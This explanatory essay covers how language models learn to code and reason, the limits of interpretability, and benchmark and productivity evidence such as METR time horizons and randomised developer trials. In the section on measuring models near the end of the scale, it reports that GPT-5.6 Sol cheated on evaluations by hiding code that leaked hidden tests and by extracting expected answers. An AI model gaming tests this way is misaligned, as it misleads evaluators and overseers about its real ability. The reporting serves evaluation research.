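# What AI models can do in software engineering and reasoning, and how little is known of how they do it

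## How a language model learns to code and reason, and what understanding it would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, an automatic procedure that runs over enormous amounts of text. Large language models now write and repair software unattended for long stretches, and they prove theorems that mathematicians had left open.

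Nobody can fully explain the computation behind these results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, calls the distance between what models do and what people know of how they do it the "interpretability gap". The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap by explaining a network's behaviour through the computation its parts perform. Engineers do know a good deal about these models exactly, starting with the arithmetic, so the gap is easy to overstate.

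### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Before a transformer processes text, a fixed procedure cuts it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a list. The fragments need not mean anything. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common procedure cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into 359, 71 and 66291.

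The network then swaps each token's number for a vector, a long list of numbers that training has set. From here on every position in the text has its own vector, and the rest of the computation consists of adding things to it. The model is a stack of layers. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93 of them, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position separately. If h is the set of vectors on entry to a layer, the layer does this (leaving out some rescaling):

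h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Both steps add to the vector, so at any depth it is the original vector plus every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and layers exchange information through it.

An attention module has several heads that work side by side. Each head computes a "query" for the current position, and a "key" and a "value" for each position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head adds to the current position's vector. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both sport and animals. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, attention can add information from it to the vector, and the animal features drop away.

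The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, then applies a simple function to each number. In the original transformer, this function set negative numbers to zero. A second matrix returns the list to the vector's original length. The entries in the longer list are called neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

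A model's weights stay fixed after training, but it computes its activations, which include the vectors and the neurons' values, anew for each input. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation and change any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

Working out what the numbers represent is harder. Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean a structure in the activations, often a direction, whose strength correlates with the presence of a concept and which, when manipulated, changes the behaviour tied to that concept. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Neurons are built into the model, but researchers need experiments to establish that a feature or circuit exists. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because features share neurons (the superposition hypothesis), so examining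 neurons one by one may not be enough to work out what the activations represent.

### Two stages of training

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, a program runs text through the network, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. This lowers the pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining for an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. Pretraining text includes code and mathematics, and a network that somehow keeps track of what a variable contains will predict the next line of a program better than one that does not. But the objective rewards accurate prediction regardless of how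 the network achieves it.

Developers usually then train the model on worked examples of good answers, and after that use reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as fixing a bug that has a test suite or solving a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model makes several different attempts at each task, and the check scores each attempt. In a common version of the method, an update then makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more probable and the tokens in worse ones less probable. Suppose four attempts at a bug fix pass 10, 6, 6 and 2 of 10 tests. The average is 6, so the update makes the first attempt more probable and the last less probable, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged.

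Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes this stage with 16 attempts per task, across software engineering, terminal use, mathematics, code and many other areas. Each attempt could run to 48,000 tokens at first and 64,000 later. The experiments in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) used eight attempts and took the share of tests passed as the reward, so a partly working repair still received some reward. Because the reward in such a scheme depends on the result, an attempt that passes the tests by a lucky shortcut receives as much as one that passes by sound reasoning.

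This stage can change a model considerably without making it larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more of this later training, spread over hundreds of domains. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding tasks. *JFinBench* (2026), an outside benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams, put the newer model 3.5 points above the older one at the same parameter count. Larger models still tended to score higher on that benchmark, with a correlation of 0.82 between score and parameter count across nine open models.

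People choose the architecture, the text, the objective, the tasks, the checks and the rule for updating, but they don't choose the weights, and in a model of this size they couldn't. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers don't need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do.

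Older software such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, was also full of numbers, but its engineers could have explained every one, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a companion page to a book that argues against building superhuman AI. The engineers would not have added a part without knowing what it was for.

### Written reasoning and agents

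A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing the next token. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, gets around this limit. The model produces intermediate text before its answer, and each token of that text becomes input for the tokens after it, so a calculation or plan that does not fit into one pass through the layers can be spread over thousands of passes. Reinforcement learning encourages written reasoning wherever it makes attempts more likely to pass the check.

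*Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) describes a coding model with two variants built from the same pretrained base, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. The written reasoning comes from the same unexplained computation as the answer, so experiments are needed to find out how far it reflects what determined the answer.

An agent is a model in a loop with tools. The model outputs a command, a surrounding program executes it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A coding agent can open files, edit them, run the tests and use the error messages to revise its edits. In one of Moonshot AI's internal tests, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking on an anatomical model with 402 muscle components. Over 167 "missions" and 420 reviews, it revised the controller until the simulated figure, which at first collapsed within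 seconds, walked for 11.2 seconds. The company picked this example, so it is poor evidence of typical performance, but it gives an idea of how long such runs are. By contrast, Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token.

### Three grades of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. That is a demanding standard, and people who say that they do or do not understand AI often have something weaker in mind. It helps to separate three grades:

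1. Forecasting performance: saying in advance how well a model will do overall, for instance what share of a set of coding tasks it will complete.
2. Predicting the case: saying what a model will do on a particular new input, including where it will fail.
3. Explaining the computation: describing what the parts do so well that an edit to one of them has the effect the description predicts, and no other.

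Adding two numbers is enough to show how passing tests can differ from understanding. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. They trained it on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, and it answered new ones with little error, so it had not simply memorised the answers. A later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports its accuracy as 99%, which would be enough to pass most tests.

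From the 99% score alone, we can't predict how a model with two layers would score, or how this one would do on longer sums. A forecast needs a regular pattern in a series of scores, from models of different sizes or sums of different lengths, but it doesn't require looking inside the network.

The score also doesn't show that the model answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The carry from the units column has to pass through the tens and the hundreds, which each sum to nine, and 0901 is the result if the carry stops at the tens. Random tests rarely expose this error. A column of random digits produces a carry by itself 45% of the time and sums to exactly nine 10% of the time. In a five-digit sum, a carry that runs through two or more columns can start in three places, so it occurs in 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.35%, of sums. A model that gets all of these sums wrong can still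 score close to 99%.

Quirke and Barez did predict this failure from their analysis of the model's left-to-right method, which implied high error on long carries, and experiment then confirmed it. But someone could also predict which sums are risky by counting past errors, without knowing how the network adds. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) sorted the errors of other addition models on 20-digit sums and found that almost all fell on sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row.

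An explanation of how a model works can be tested by editing the model and checking whether its output changes as the explanation predicts. Quirke and Barez suggested that the feed-forward block in their model held a table of 60 combinations, but they did not show this by experiment. Later studies ran such experiments on similar models. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports that removing the final feed-forward block of a two-layer model made it get a digit wrong whenever that digit needed a carry, and that manually adding the missing 1 corrected all of those digits. Quirke and colleagues trained more accurate models and swapped activations so that only the deciding carry changed. This changed the affected digit of the answer and no others, and matched control swaps did not have that effect.

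The explanation is incomplete even for a network of roughly 10 million parameters doing primary-school arithmetic. Quirke and colleagues identified 48 of the 152 components in one five-digit model as useful. When they replaced the other components with average values, the model retained 94% of its accuracy. With a harsher kind of replacement, it retained 62%.

### Fast on forecasts, slow on explanations

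Researchers are quickly getting better at forecasting how well models will perform, but are improving only slowly at explaining the computation that produces the performance. Progress in predicting individual cases falls somewhere in between and depends heavily on the task. Slow progress in explanation is compatible with real discoveries inside networks, and it does not imply that networks are unknowable.

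Progress has been regular enough that people can forecast the next few months by extending the trend, without a theory of what the models are doing. On the capability index of the research organisation Epoch AI, the leading score rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 150 that August and 158.6 in early March 2026, a little over one point a month in both periods.

There is no comparable curve for progress in explaining models. Barez and colleagues describe existing explanations as often incomplete and hard to scale to large models, and they warn that a mechanism that has passed a causal test may still not give reliable control of the behaviour. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had resolved the problem of opaque models. If Anyone Builds It recounts that Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability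 team at Google DeepMind, called the statement false, and that a partner at the firm later conceded that it was. If Anyone Builds It also offers a guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be, a wide range that mostly reflects the lack of a unit for measuring this kind of progress.

Keller and Eisenmann use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to locate the difficulty. Marr held that we have to study an information-processing system at the level of the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical material that carries out the procedure. Engineers wrote a language model's training objective, and they know its hardware and every matrix multiplication it performs. But they lack a description of the procedure that is shorter and easier to understand than the multiplications themselves.

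Language models are hard to understand even when their weights are public. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reports that anyone can download that model's weights. There are 2.8 trillion of them. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, is one of the largest programs whose source is public, and sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* counts about 43.2 million lines in it. That makes roughly 65,000 weights for every line of Linux. Kimi K3 activates only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but that is still about 2,400 per line. A line of code usually holds more information than a single weight, so these ratios don't measure how much harder the model is to understand. The more important difference is that programmers wrote the lines of Linux for a purpose, with names for the variables and often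 comments, while the weights have no names or comments to explain what they do.

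## Tests of coding and reasoning ability

People can check whether a program works without examining the weights of the model that wrote it. Most evidence about what models can do comes from checks like this, which developers and outside evaluators collect into benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for scoring the answers. In a typical coding benchmark, an agent receives a description of a problem and a copy of the code, and works until it submits a result. A script then tests the result, and the score is the percentage of tasks whose results pass.

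Percentage scores are awkward for tracking progress because they mean little unless we know how hard the tasks are, and they can't rise above 100% however much models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to solve both problems by measuring difficulty in human working time. It reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

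### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. The people it hires have never seen the code before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who already knew the project would usually need less time.

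Next, METR connects the model to a harness, the program that gives an agent its tools and runs the loop. It adjusts this setup on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six independent times on each task in the main suite, up to a limit on tokens and time. A scorer marks each run as a pass or a failure. METR's staff, helped by keyword searches and language models, flag runs that may have passed by cheating, and several reviewers decide which of these to rescore.

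The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which we can rewrite as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model passes a task, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, p follows an S-shaped logistic curve. When t equals h, p is one half, whatever β is. A program finds the h and β that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

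Suppose an agent passes 94% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks (these numbers are invented). The odds of success are then about 16 to 1, 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. The odds fall by a factor of four each time the tasks get four times longer, so β is 1 and the odds are h/t. At one hour the odds are 4, so h, the agent's time horizon, is four hours, even though the suite contains no four-hour task.

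The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. This agent's 80% horizon is one hour. If β were 2, an agent with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of two hours. Real models can improve on one measure and hardly at all on the other. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

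A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do. A task's length also has to come from a single piece of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

METR published its first estimates in March 2025, based on 170 tasks. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026), GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, then among the newest models, had one of nearly an hour. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months over those six years.

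METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a scorer was faulty or easy to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. It then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of these horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

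| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] | +7% |
| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |

The models were the same, so these changes come almost entirely from the choice of tasks and chance. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend steepened. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall.

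The enlarged suite soon became too easy. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was much too low.

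In September, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities on five difficult tasks. One was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added far longer tasks than those in the earlier suites, as well as more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report from the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. In early 2026, *METR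 Time Horizons* had already put the growth at tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

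Models still improved at evaluation design. METR calls newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If no design was useful, the bar is presumably set lower than usefulness. According to Faisal's summary, however, no model clears the bar on judgment-heavy work, so the secondhand accounts don't quite agree. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

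One possible explanation for the difference is that developers can't easily apply reinforcement learning to work that can't be checked automatically, such as choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation. Of the measures it examined, the three that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The researchers warn that progress may not have accelerated elsewhere.

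### Measuring models near the end of the scale

When a model passes most of the longest tasks in a suite, its estimated horizon depends on very little data. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks, and the suite ends at 16 hours. If it passes half of its runs on the 16-hour tasks, its horizon is 16 hours. If it passes 60%, the curve through the two points crosses 50% at about 50 hours, beyond any task in the suite. At 70%, it crosses at about 1,250 hours. Ten percentage points on a handful of tasks thus raise the estimate from a little over a week of work to 31 weeks. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using.

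Cheating makes this problem worse. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same simple harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the problem as intended. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR adds that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

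Statistical choices also affect the estimates, though less than cheating did here. In March 2026, METR fixed an error in its fitting procedure, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It also tried several other reasonable curves on the results for Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. Some of this variation comes from failures on very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost certainly pass a task of a few minutes, so an occasional failure there flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better.

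The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates made without a timed attempt fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

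Another correction, in the opposite direction, raises METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%. It accounts for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages leave out (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. It can be steadier than the horizons because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon, which leaves the time from one doubling to the next unchanged. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that the available data can't exclude. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster than the people who timed the easy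 ones would have.

Time horizons can double at a steady rate while ability grows unevenly, because the same increase in human time doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the rapid growth in their time horizons over that period probably took less improvement in ability than it appears to on the chart.

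Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, generalizes the objection. Saying that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. On this view, "tenfold a year" is true of human hours, but we can't infer from it how much more capable the models have become.

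Some critics think METR's tests underestimate models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not using Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses, which the post credits with much of the practical improvement in coding agents during 2025. METR now lists both among the harnesses it chooses from. The post also asks for more tasks that take between 16 hours and five days, a request that METR's November update has partly met.

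Cotra doubts that time horizons still apply to projects that take weeks or months. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a team can split a month-long project into pieces and write down how they fit together. If all long projects could be split this way, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, and there would be no longer horizon to measure. Cotra expects this to be only partly true, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough could itself take two months.

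### SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam

SWE-bench Verified went from difficult for AI models to nearly solved in less than two years. It has 500 real problems from public Python projects, which human reviewers checked for clarity. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the edit solves the problem. When OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, its GPT-4o solved 33%. According to a comment in tdo's thread, the best score was about 64% in spring 2025 and 75% when GPT-5 came out that August. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and, two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to a commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

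The same commenter had worked out a formula for converting these scores into time horizons, but had never published it because nobody knew the highest score a model could honestly reach. Some tasks in any benchmark have faulty tests or leave out necessary information. If such tasks make up 5% of the total, a score of 94% is almost perfect, but if they make up 1%, a model with that score still fails several fair tasks. The formula put Opus 4.6 at six hours, half of METR's estimate, and Mythos Preview at 34.4 hours. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that horizons were doubling every 24 days.

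High scores on this benchmark are also hard to interpret because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The problems and the programmers' original fixes both come from public projects, so a model that saw a fix in pretraining may be able to reproduce it from memory. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private to avoid this, but the public ones can still raise the same doubt. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks, including one on which the previous model had always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded. Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate, since Opus 4.6 does especially well on optimisation problems in general.

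Software projects also require more than passing the tests. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench changes that had passed, because the code was of poor quality or broke a project's conventions.

Researchers can replace SWE-bench Verified with a combination of benchmarks of different difficulty, so that the harder ones still separate models when the easier ones no longer do. Epoch AI does this with its capability index and has made separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A combined index postpones saturation, but researchers must keep adding harder benchmarks. Lewis's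 objection to METR's hours also applies to the index's points.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic reasoning, had a similar history. Experts wrote its questions, which span many disciplines and have short answers that a program or another model can mark. Phan and colleagues, in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Less than two years later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2.

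The first scores were low partly because the makers had tried out candidate questions on the leading models of the time and kept those that the models got wrong. Fable 5.2 could also use tools, which makes the comparison uneven, although tools alone can't account for a rise this large. The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 68% on it.

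### What a pass can tell us

A model that passes a test without cheating can produce a working solution to that task in the harness used. Such a pass is strong evidence of ability, whether or not the model "really" reasons. Many passes on varied private tasks are also evidence that the model will pass a similar share of similar tasks.

The forecast gets weaker as the work becomes less like METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR's researchers found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the result as a whole. The difference appears to be large inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found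 that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

A pass provides much less evidence about how a model solved a problem than about whether it can solve it. Suppose three models fix the same bug. One reproduces a memorized fix from a public repository, another works out the cause from the error message, and the third tries common repairs until one works. If they submit the same edit, they get the same mark. Researchers can read the record of each run for signs of copying or cheating, as METR does, but that record contains only what the model wrote and did, not the computation that produced the text.

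On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time were all that mattered, most of these tasks would have had mixed results. Something other than length therefore affects which tasks GPT-5 consistently completes and which it consistently fails, and it may differ from what makes a task easy or hard for a person. xAI's Grok 4 failed some tasks that take a person two seconds. METR's formula describes each task only by its length and each model by two fitted numbers, so two models with the same curve may solve different tasks, or solve the same task by different computations.

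## Evidence from software work in companies and open-source projects

Benchmarks test an agent working alone on a prepared task. At work, a developer chooses the task, explains it to the agent, reads the result and often has to fix it, so a model with a long time horizon may still save its user very little time. Researchers can measure the time saved most cleanly by randomly assigning which tasks or people get the AI.

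### Randomised experiments

METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them faster.

The estimate is long out of date, as are the early-2025 tools it was based on. But the developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because companies often measure the benefits of AI by asking their staff. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight, partly because METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

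In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that with AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

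METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has nine ten-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 110 hours to 87.5, a saving of about 20%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5%.

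METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who did unrelated work while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, conclude that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much more.

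As an alternative, METR considered giving everyone the same task, and in November 2026 it piloted a version in which nobody had to work without AI (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

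This design stops people from choosing their tasks and gives them less reason to drop out. But it compares one AI model with another, so it can't show how much time either saves compared with working by hand. The ratio also depends on how progress slows down, and in optimisation the later gains are often harder to get than the first ones. If the Opus 4.6 users hardly improved their scripts after the fifth hour, a slightly better script would look like a large saving of time. The pilot also covered only one task, and its results can be scored by a program, which is the kind of goal that suits current models best.

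### Why more code need not mean more finished software

Trials of single tasks can't show how AI affects a whole company's output. One alternative is to count what developers produce, such as pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). For example, the number of pull requests at a firm might double after it adopts AI, while the share it later reverts doesn't rise.

The steady revert rate would make it unlikely that the extra code was simply broken. But it wouldn't show that the developers had produced twice as much value, because people whose managers count pull requests can split the same work into smaller ones or make minor improvements they would previously have left alone.

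Developers may also work differently once they have AI, in ways that a count of changes doesn't measure. METR reports that some participants in the second trial said they took on different types of tasks with agents, choosing ones that suited the AI's strengths. Some also said that the quality of the code or the amount of documentation and testing differed.

Even if all the extra code is useful, the number of releases can rise far less than the amount of code, as a simple model shows. Suppose that writing code takes up a share s of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes this part k times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

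1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose developers spend 40% of their time writing code, and the rest on things like deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and waiting for each other. If AI doubles the speed of coding, each release takes 20% less time, so releases rise by 25%. Even if AI wrote all code instantly, releases would rise by only 67%.

In the model, the other work stays the same, but somebody has to review every additional pull request. If the reviewers are already busy, doubling the number of pull requests makes the queue longer. AI can also help with reviewing, which would offset some of this.

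Some of the extra code may never have been meant for release. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed (how much less time tasks take) from gains in value to the developer, the team or its leadership. Someone who uses an agent to write a small tool in one hour instead of ten works ten times faster, but the gain in value is much smaller if the tool wasn't worth ten hours to anyone.

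### OpenAI's and Google's own figures

AI companies can record what their own agents do, which gives them better data than outsiders have. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. The company added that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

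OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers inputs such as the use of agents relative to labour costs and outputs such as experiments and lines of code changed. Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rate varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of those checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

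The agents could fit the description of an "intern" that can do several days' work and still fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, if they succeed at longer tasks only some of the time. The 46% success rate also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. They may keep tasks they consider hopeless, which raises the rate, and hand over harder ones as they come to trust the agents, which lowers it. The rate could therefore stay level for months even if the agents improved a great deal.

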